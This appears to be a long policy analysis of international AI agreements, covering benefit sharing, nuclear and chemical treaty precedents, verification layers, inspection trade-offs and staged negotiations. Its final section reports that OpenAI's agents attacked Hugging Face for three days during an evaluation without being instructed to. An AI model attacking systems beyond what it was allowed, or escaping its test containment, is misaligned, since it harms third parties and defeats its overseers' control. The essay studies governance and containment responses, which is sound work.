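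If the programme in the example had only a 10% chance of success, it would be worth −1, and the state would not start it, even without payment. Most countries are probably in this position. They have no frontier programme to give up, so nobody has to pay them for restraint, although the other members might still pay for their help with inspections, export controls or votes. Payment for restraint would therefore go to a few capable states, not to the poorest countries. A few governments might also announce programmes they never meant to fund, to get paid for cancelling them.

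The form of the payment matters as much as its size. Suppose the members pay a state in chips that it can keep if it leaves, and the chips cut the cost of its own programme from 2 to 1. The programme's net value rises from 1 to 2, so the state has a stronger reason to leave than it had to stay out before joining. Hosted access to AI systems avoids this problem because it ends when the state leaves.

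Giving chips to a lagging state for the sake of stability could draw it into the race to build advanced AI. If the chips raised its chance of success from 10% to 30%, a programme that was not worth starting could become worthwhile. Dennis and colleagues warn of this, citing a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which a narrower gap can lead a lagging state to join a race it would have avoided. Sharing finished products, or the money they earn, carries less of this risk than sharing the means to build AI.

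### What earlier treaties delivered

Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The IAEA provides much of the practical help through its technical cooperation programme, which trains staff and supplies equipment for purposes such as cancer treatment and pest control. In the 1990s, it helped Zanzibar eradicate the tsetse fly from its main island by releasing sterilised males. Dennis and colleagues cite the programme as a precedent for training AI engineers.

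Much of the help has little to do with power stations. That is part of its appeal, because a radiotherapy machine doesn't bring a state closer to a nuclear bomb. An AI agreement could likewise start with narrow tools, such as those that analyze X-rays or detect crop diseases.

Developing countries have long complained about how the IAEA funds technical cooperation, its help for poorer members. This help depends largely on voluntary contributions, so the agency can't count on the money. Funding for inspections is usually reliable because most of it comes from the regular budget, to which member states must pay assessed contributions. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by funding both inspections and assistance from a single budget that members must pay into.

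Nuclear aid has also helped a state make a bomb. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974, which it called a peaceful explosion. The case shows that a promise of peaceful use is weak protection once the recipient owns the equipment. It isn't evidence that Article IV failed, because the deal predates the NPT and India never joined the treaty.

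The IAEA later had some success in separating safer help from more dangerous help. In 2006, its board declined to assist Iran with a heavy-water reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium. The UN Security Council then limited the agency's technical cooperation with Iran to areas such as food, medicine and safety. Iran continued to build the reactor without the agency's help.

A more direct payment for restraint went badly. In 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors and regular deliveries of fuel oil. The oil often arrived late, the reactors fell years behind schedule, and the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. The deal collapsed soon afterwards, and nobody ever finished the reactors. Even so, the freeze had stopped plutonium production at North Korea's main site for eight years.

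Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention promise to help a member that suffers or faces an attack with chemical weapons (Article X) and to support trade and scientific exchange in chemicals for peaceful purposes (Article XI). The OPCW, which implements the treaty, trains chemists and emergency workers under these provisions.

Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention has caused a lasting dispute. Members of the Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries formed in 1985, restrict sales of chemicals and equipment that could help someone make weapons. Iran and several developing countries have argued that these controls violate the article's promise of free exchange. The exporters reply that they have also promised not to help anyone make chemical weapons. An AI treaty that promised access to technology while some of its members restricted chip exports would probably cause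 the same argument, unless it listed which exports a member may refuse.

Article X avoids that dispute because protective equipment helps the victim without doing much for an attacker. Dennis and colleagues describe AI equivalents, such as systems that defend networks or detect disease outbreaks. They also note that the United States shares data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions. Both giver and recipient gain from this kind of sharing, so it requires less trust than most.

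The nuclear and chemical treaties have nearly universal membership, but that doesn't show that aid persuaded states to join. Most members had no weapons programme to give up, and they also gained security from their neighbours' promises.

More recent environmental treaties contain similar bargains. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes the Nagoya Protocol, in rough terms, as a deal in which countries are paid for genetic resources. The High Seas Treaty, which entered into force in January 2026, provides for the fair sharing of benefits from marine resources (MercoPress, *High Seas Treaty enters into force*, 2026). The EU has set up a €40 million programme to support the treaty, with €10 million already available for technical assistance (The Brussels Times, *EU welcomes High Seas Treaty entering into force as conservation milestone*). AI differs because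 companies already own the models and chips, whereas no company owned the high seas before the treaty. Countries that want a share of AI's benefits therefore have to offer something in return, such as minerals, data, markets or political support.

### What was on offer in 2026

China has made benefit sharing a central part of its AI diplomacy. It first proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). A year later, Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to "the call of the Global South" (Xinhua, 2026, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*). Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and eight more signed two weeks later, as the Beijing news site Qianlong reported.

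By 9 November, China had become the first of the 38 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization to approve ratification. A foreign ministry spokesman quoted by the Chinese business outlet Yicai said China would work to get the organisation running, focusing on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. The organisation therefore had members and a headquarters in Shanghai but was not yet delivering much. Its aims, as reported in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), are that AI should be beneficial, safe and fair. These aims do not commit any member to providing a set amount of money or computing power.

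Xi's more specific offer was 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is 1,000 a year, or fewer than eight per country if about 130 countries share them equally. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that some of the places are for seminars. But skills are hard to take back, so the training creates less dependence on China than access to Chinese models would.

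The UN's largest proposal is a global AI fund, for which Secretary-General Guterres announced a $3 billion target in February 2026 without naming any donors. He said the fund would pay for skills, data, affordable computing and "inclusive ecosystems" in developing countries, and called the target less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (News, 2026). The same amount would pay for about three frontier training runs at $1 billion of computing each, a cost that Dennis and colleagues thought developers might reach by 2027. It could train many engineers and connect many schools, but it would not let poorer countries compete at the frontier.

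Guterres made this proposal at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which he called the first major AI summit anchored in the Global South, according to The Tribune's *AI future can’t be dictated by a few countries or billionaires* (2026). A summit can give poorer countries more influence over the agenda, but it can't oblige anyone to pay. India wants to build AI as well as use it. Its national AI programme relies partly on adapting open models, which nobody can withdraw. India signed the US-led San Francisco Declaration in November and was not among the first 29 members of China's organisation.

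The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres named capacity as one of four priorities, alongside safety, human rights and transparency, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The two days gave enough time to hear demands but not to settle who would pay. Dennis and colleagues had suggested negotiating benefit sharing at the Dialogue because it includes poorer countries, though they warned that UN processes often move too slowly for AI.

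American offers have been more commercial. The US government pledged $100 million in 2024 for a partnership on access to AI in developing countries. Between January 2020 and September 2023, its export bank authorised nearly $8 million in loans to help countries buy American AI. These sums are small compared with what the leading companies spend, and the loans mainly help American exporters.

Competition between providers could help recipients, because a government with offers from rival sides can refuse bad terms more easily than one with a single supplier. For example, Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists Kenya as a founding member, and Kenya also belongs to the network of AI testing institutes that includes the United States. Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, have announced a $1 billion digital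 programme in Kenya.

### Safe sharing and dependence

The most serious objection to sharing is that it could spread dangerous capabilities. A country that receives chips for weather forecasting, for example, can use them to train other models. Dennis and colleagues accept that the harm could outweigh the benefits, and that poorer countries might suffer most because they have fewer resources to respond.

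Their main reply is structured access, in which the developer keeps the model's weights on its own servers and users send questions over the internet. The developer can then refuse dangerous requests, limit how far customers modify the model, and cut off anyone who misuses it. Cloud companies could similarly check what kind of work a customer runs on shared chips, to prevent anyone from secretly training a high-risk model.

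Hosted access is much safer than giving away the weights, but users can still get around a model's safeguards or train an imitation on its answers. Companies may restrict access to prevent this, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warns that such restrictions can rule out uses with large social benefits.

The control that makes hosted access safe also makes the recipient dependent. If a country uses a foreign model to run its hospital bookings, tax office and schools, the government that controls access can threaten to cut it off over a trade dispute or a UN vote. The brief US curbs on foreign access to Anthropic's models showed that a government can restrict access. A powerful state could also block technology that would otherwise have spread, then offer to lift the restriction in return for concessions.

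A treaty could require long notice before anyone cuts off civilian services, except in cases of proven misuse. Recipients could also use several suppliers and keep a downloaded model as a backup. If open models stay only months behind the frontier, losing access would do a hospital little harm. But if a non-proliferation agreement banned the release of dangerous models, the hospital's backup would be older. That would still be good enough for most hospitals, though an army or a cyber defence agency might find it useless.

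Even when both sides agree on safe terms, the giver may not deliver what it promised. The UN has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that level. Promises to share the benefits of AI could be kept even less often, because a leading state will be least willing to share when the technology is most valuable. A recipient that had planned around a broken promise could end up more vulnerable than if it had received no promise at all.

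If the members paid a state each year for that year's restraint, neither side would lose much if the other stopped doing its part. That suits a state that can restart its programme, but not one that has dismissed its engineers and would need years to replace them. Such a state should ask for more of the payment in advance, perhaps held in an account that a neutral party controls.

Another option is to give the recipients an asset instead of a promise. Dennis and colleagues discuss a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. Its income would rise with the companies' profits, and so probably with the disruption AI caused. Governments would not have to vote for new aid each year, but they would have to buy the shares early, before the windfall made them expensive. The fund would lose money if the companies failed.

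## Which goals can stand in one agreement

An agreement can serve several goals at once. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three purposes: disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival. Scholars disagree about which is right, but governments have pursued several together, and the Nixon administration combined them in the ABM Treaty. Governments could do the same with AI as long as they can check compliance with every part of the agreement, the states that each part depends on will join, and no part defeats the purpose of another.

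### What the parties would have to check

| Goal | What the parties would check | How intrusive the checks are | Which states must join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Tests of frontier models, or the conduct of armies and agencies | Medium for models, high for military uses | Every state that has the capability or could soon get it |
| Halt | Where AI chips are, what they compute, and what researchers work on | Very high | The United States and China, then any state that could host a large training run |
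| Common safety standards | Whether tests are authentic and companies take the required precautions | Medium | Every state with a frontier developer |
| Non-proliferation | Chip sales, the security of model weights, and open releases | Low for chips, medium for weights | The chip producers, and every state with a frontier developer |
| Balance-of-power guarantee | Total computing power, and perhaps capabilities and armed forces | High | The rival powers |
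| Sovereignty guarantee | Weapons and military research | Very high | The leading state and those it could threaten |
| Strategic stability | Whether warnings arrive and someone answers them | Low | Any states that might fight each other |
| Benefit sharing | Whether money or access arrives, and how recipients use it | Low to medium | A few givers and many recipients |

The intrusiveness ratings are rough judgements. For example, a hotline needs hardly any inspection, but an agreement to limit weapons for strategic stability would need a lot.

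Several goals depend on the same evidence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that rules on safety, halts, benefit sharing and military limits all require inspectors to find out which models, data and code someone used. Inspectors can then run the tests each rule requires. The working paper, not yet peer reviewed at the time, describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself if governments fully developed it.

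| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of what they do, for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with what the owner declared | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate how much the chips computed, and trusted computers repeat part of the work | Unsolved technical problems |
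| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Effectiveness depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state collects its own evidence | Other countries can't easily verify it |

The last three need little new technology, so governments could start on them soon. Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras as soon as a government let them in. Limiting the data that leaves a group of chips would also take only minor changes to existing equipment. The chips could then still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run elsewhere. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one kind of guarantee processor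 in under two years, then add it to existing chips. Most other methods needed years of research.

Giving inspectors physical access can often make up for missing verification technology. A government that wants an agreement soon therefore has to accept more inspectors. If it can't, it has to wait for better verification devices.

Several imperfect layers together can be much more likely to expose a violation than one alone. If each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, and they failed independently, the three that rely on people would expose it 66% of the time and all six would expose it 88% of the time. In practice, the failures would be partly linked. For example, interviews and whistleblower programmes both work badly where people are afraid to speak.

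The six layers also fit a safety standard that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, but a halt at the lower ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty would need closer monitoring. Baker and colleagues designed the layers for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 3,000 chips would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, nine times MIRI's ceiling.

### When inspections reveal too much

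A state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states don't do this, despite the cost of arms races, because inspections reveal more than compliance. Someone who checks a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state gains more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. If no level of transparency meets both requirements, no agreement is possible.

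A simplified version of their model shows how much openness is needed to deter cheating. Let *p* be the chance that a secret project succeeds before anyone reacts, and *q* the chance that inspectors catch a project that hasn't succeeded yet. Let *G* be the gain from success compared with being caught and punished, *k* the cost of the project, and *R* the reward for compliance, which the state loses once others know what it has done. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the state complies if

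[*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)] × *R* ≥ *p* × *G* − *k*.

If *p* is 20%, *G* is 50, *k* is 2 and *R* is 15, inspectors have to catch at least 42% of unfinished projects. If faster research raises *p* to 30%, they have to catch at least 81%. Suppose that inspections that catch more than 60% would also make an attack worthwhile. The two states could then reach an agreement in the slower case but not in the faster one, even though neither has become more hostile. If AI speeds up weapons research, it could make agreements harder to reach in the same way.

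In one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the war in 2003. Between the world wars, by contrast, governments were able to limit large warships because spies could count them without inspections.

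The trade-off is most severe when the banned item is small, quick to produce or similar to something civilian, and when the site holds other secrets. AI models fit this description well. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states don't want arms control to limit valuable civilian uses. Large data centres are easier to check than models because they are few, conspicuous and often privately owned.

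Verifying sovereignty guarantees would expose the most secrets, because inspectors would have to examine the weapons a state relies on for its defence. A halt with a research ban would expose the next most. MIRI's draft suggests placing American and Chinese auditors inside selected organisations, where they could hardly avoid learning other secrets. Non-proliferation would expose less if it relied on tracking chips from the factory, and with a hotline governments would share only what they chose to.

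Any goal that requires visits to data centres would involve revealing their location and layout, which are sensitive in themselves. A state that relies on the threat of sabotage, as under MAIM, would want this information about its rival. Baker and colleagues recommend monitoring devices that confirm compliance without exposing models, data or code. These would address much of the worry about theft, but would not hide a data centre's location or layout.

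The same inspection may also threaten one country more than another. Coe and Vaynman compare a state with a free press and civilian-owned sites to one where the government conceals much more and the military runs the sites. Inspections threaten the second state more because they reveal more that outsiders don't already know. The Chinese government might therefore resist visits that American companies could tolerate. The American position would change if those companies did more secret military work in the same data centres.

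### Strict terms or many members

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that states comply with most treaties largely because most treaties require little of them.

Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In one example, two states agree to cut tariffs, and if one cheats, the other suspends the deal. A two-period suspension is enough to support a 5% cut, but even a permanent suspension can't support a cut of more than about 37%. A deep limit on AI would face a similar problem if its members stood to gain a lot from cheating.

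Strict terms may also keep states out. According to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, the economist Scott Barrett predicted in 1994 that environmental agreements would have either many signatories that promise very little or a few that promise a lot. Barrett's *Consensus Treaties* (2002) shows that countries can often do better with a "broad but shallow" treaty than with a narrow but demanding one, if the broad treaty takes effect only when everyone joins.

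It is unclear how general this trade-off is. Downs and colleagues suggest that excluding states likely to cheat could let the rest adopt and enforce stricter terms, but they say they do not know whether governments must choose between depth and membership. Gilligan (2004) argues that the trade-off arises only under certain conditions and suggests the Montreal Protocol as a possible exception. The protocol entered into force with only 29 states and the European Community, but they accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of the chemicals it limited.

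AI may be another partial exception, because the same rule can require large policy changes from one member and small ones from another. A ban on frontier training would transform American and Chinese policy, but Kenya has no frontier developer to stop. Its government might still object to inspections or to losing the benefits of future models. Even so, a halt could have many members without requiring much of most of them, though the United States and China would be the hardest to persuade.

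Who needs to join an agreement also depends on who could defeat its purpose. Two governments can run a useful hotline by themselves, and chip controls can work with a few producers, but a ban on releasing dangerous open-weight models has to cover every capable developer.

Adding members can also cause problems. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* examines whether the world trade system, which decides by consensus, became less effective as it grew. MIRI's draft would avoid this problem by giving vetoes only to its small council. The order in which states join could also matter, a question *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* raises about international institutions in general.

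How a treaty defines a violation also affects enforcement. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried with little success to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea. They then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Rules on AI chips are attractive for the same reason, since officials can check equipment more easily than behaviour. But the comparison is weaker for safety, because separate tanks directly reduced oil pollution, while a properly registered chip can still run a dangerous model.

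### Goals that conflict and goals that help each other

Benefit sharing conflicts with non-proliferation when the benefit is the dangerous technology itself. The two goals fit together much better if members share money, narrow tools or access to hosted models. Baker and colleagues explain how a recipient could check that it was getting what the giver had promised. Monitoring could show that the answers came from the named model, and even that this model outperformed the developer's others. The recipient would then know if it was getting an inferior version, though it would still depend on the giver.

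A halt conflicts with the leading country's wish to stay ahead, but the United States would keep some of its advantage under MIRI's draft. Owners could keep running existing models, so a country with more chips could still use AI more widely in its economy. That might make a halt easier for the United States to accept and less attractive to China. If the parties also capped total computing power to reassure China, the United States would lose that advantage too.

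A cap can support a balance-of-power guarantee because both require the parties to measure computing power, but they may need different limits. A limit on each training run addresses the danger of one very capable system, while a limit on a country's total computing power addresses the danger that it will outgrow its rivals. The same inspectors could check both. If researchers later solved the safety problem, the parties could lift the limit on training runs and keep the one on total computing power, provided the treaty treated them separately from the start.

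Benefit sharing and restraint can also support each other. If members pay a state for holding back, the inspections that confirm its restraint also justify the next payment. Common safety standards and strategic stability are even easier to combine, because when companies have to report accidents to their own government, that government has useful information to share with a rival state.

### One bargain, several agreements or a series of stages

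States could trade concessions on one goal for gains on another in a comprehensive agreement that each had to accept or reject as a whole. China might accept export controls on dangerous models in return for a limit on American computing power, and lower-income states might support both in return for money.

But a dispute over one part could then block everything. If a bargain had five parts, and each independently had an 80% chance of winning agreement, all five would succeed only 33% of the time. If governments negotiated the parts separately, four of the five would succeed on average. Trades between the parts would improve the odds of the full bargain, perhaps considerably, but only if the governments valued the parts differently enough to make a deal.

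Separate agreements are easier to start, but powerful states might sign only the ones that suit them. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, recommends separate but linked climate agreements on individual gases. He argues that a treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, and that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy. For AI, governments could similarly negotiate an incident agreement, a security agreement for chips and models, and a benefit fund, and make access to the fund depend on taking part in the security agreement. The incident agreement would remain separate, so a dispute over money would not shut it down.

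Scher and colleagues describe a third path, which starts with modest steps and ends with the halt they propose. They call this path a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

| Stage | Main steps | Goals served |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and China rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also begin research on verification. | Red lines, strategic stability |
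| 2 | They open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on high-consequence systems, and announce major training runs in advance. States start to pool resources. | Strategic stability, benefit sharing |
| 3 | They negotiate the training ban and test ways to verify it. More countries make safety commitments. | Preparation for a halt, common safety standards |
| 4 | The full agreement takes effect. | Halt, non-proliferation |
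| 5 | Governments direct their efforts to alignment and to problems such as misuse and concentrated power. | Conditions for ending the halt |
| 6 | The world puts the solutions into practice and develops superintelligence safely. | The end of the halt |

By late 2026, the United States and China had begun parts of the first two stages. They had an incident channel and, according to Bessent, an understanding on military decisions. They had not published any promise not to attack each other's infrastructure with AI.

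Stages let governments learn whether a rival keeps small promises before they rely on large ones. They also give engineers time to build devices for less intrusive inspections. In the second stage, however, each country would disclose the locations and capacities of its data centres before anyone has accepted a limit, which exposes targets in exchange for very little. The parties could reduce this risk by reporting only total computing power at first and exchanging locations when the ban takes effect.

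The other weakness is that AI may advance faster than the negotiations. A state that benefits from the early stages could also refuse to go further. Setting dates in advance would help only if missing them had consequences.

A change of government can interrupt this process, but it can also give negotiators a new chance to reach agreement. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. Negotiators therefore have a reason to prepare drafts even while current leaders refuse to sign them.

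### What governments endorsed or refused in 2026

The United States endorsed limited forms of strategic stability and non-proliferation. It agreed with China on a dialogue and an incident channel, and said it wanted to keep the most powerful models from non-state groups. In the San Francisco Declaration, it promised to protect sensitive technologies from "hostile actors". President Trump refused a slowdown, so he would presumably refuse a halt too. Bessent insisted on keeping the American lead, which came close to refusing any balance-of-power guarantee. On safety, US agencies issued voluntary practices for incidents with AI agents, and Bessent expected to exchange testing methods with China.

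China endorsed the same dialogue and channel, and Xi called for AI to stay under human control. China was the most active on benefit sharing, through the World AI Cooperation Organization and its offer of training places. Its foreign ministry objected to closed, exclusive groupings, so it is unlikely to accept non-proliferation rules written by US allies. China did not endorse a halt. A state newspaper attacked Amodei's proposed slowdown as a way to hold China back, but this is weaker evidence of China's opposition than an official refusal would be.

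The European Union's clearest commitment was to common standards. Its rules on AI models became enforceable in August, and it was the first to ratify the Council of Europe's convention. EU law also bans some uses of AI, which makes the EU a natural supporter of red lines on use. But neither its AI Act nor the convention stops companies from building more capable models. Some European leaders went further than the EU. Finland's president, for example, helped launch the call for control of frontier models.

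Lower-income states have different interests and no common position. The agreements they joined suggest that many want a share of the technology, though a signature doesn't show which of an organisation's aims persuaded a government. Kenya joined both China's organisation and the testing network that includes the United States. India, a lower-middle-income country that wants to build its own AI, signed the American-led declaration. Neither government seems to regard benefit sharing and safety as alternatives.

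On this evidence, one agreement could soon cover incident reporting, shared testing methods and some access for poorer countries. None of the four has refused these in principle. They are acceptable partly because they require few intrusive inspections, but they would do little to stop a race.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a test case for all eight goals. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and data, which had 8 million users in April 2025 according to Scher and colleagues. OpenAI's agents attacked the company for three days during an evaluation, although nobody had told them to, and OpenAI took another week to realise that its agents were probably responsible.

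| Goal | What an agreement would have required before | What it would have required afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines | No model able to carry out such an attack, or effective measures to stop models from doing so | Withdrawal of the model, unless the harm fell below the agreed level |
| Halt | No training of the model, if the ceiling was already in force | No new models above the ceiling, though existing ones could stay in use |
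| Common safety standards | A secure test environment and close supervision of the agents | A prompt report, an audit, and a pause if the risk was unacceptable |
| Non-proliferation | Protection of the model's weights from theft | An investigation of whether anyone had gained access to dangerous models |
| Balance-of-power guarantee | Limits on computing or capability, but no particular rule on containment | Perhaps new tests, if the attack revealed an unexpected capability |
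| Sovereignty guarantee | Limits on offensive systems that threaten other states | Proof that the agents were not a state weapon, if they had entered foreign systems |
| Strategic stability | Fast domestic reporting and a staffed channel to other governments | A warning to any government whose systems were at risk |
| Benefit sharing | Access to defensive tools for countries that lack them | Technical help for affected users, including those in poorer countries |

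A halt would have been the surest way to prevent this attack, but only if it had started before OpenAI trained the model. Under MIRI's draft, a halt signed in June 2026 would have let OpenAI keep using a model it already had. Governments would have needed a separate rule on how companies test and run existing models.

Common safety standards address the immediate failure more directly, but most proposed standards require more evaluations, and the agents escaped during an evaluation. A treaty that required dangerous tests without specifying how to contain them could lead to more such accidents. The rules for test environments therefore have to be at least as strict as those for releasing a model, particularly when testers ask the model to attack something.

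Most of the six layers of verification would not have helped much. They are meant to show whether large-scale computing matches what its owner declared, and OpenAI could have truthfully declared that it was running an evaluation. The attack was probably also too small. Even if the agents had used 5,000 chips for all three days, the total would be 15,000 chip-days, less than 6% of what 3,000 chips provide in three months. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI might be dangerous even in small deployments. Network taps and on-chip features might help verify some security rules inside a data centre, but someone would still have to watch the agents while they worked.

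MIRI's draft also lets a party request a challenge inspection when it has credible information about dangerous activity. The country concerned must grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision, and each country can face up to 20 challenge inspections a year. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States could have blocked an inspection of OpenAI. A refusal would have raised suspicion, but China would not have learned from it what had happened. In this case a duty to report would have worked faster than an inspection, once OpenAI knew it had something to report.

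OpenAI and Hugging Face are based in the United States, so the US government could have imposed the containment and reporting rules without a treaty. It would need a treaty to get the same precautions from a Chinese developer whose agents might enter an American company's network. The Chinese government has the same interest in how OpenAI runs its tests. Containment and incident reporting are therefore a promising exchange between the two governments, since each would give up little of its competitive position and get protection that its own laws can't provide.
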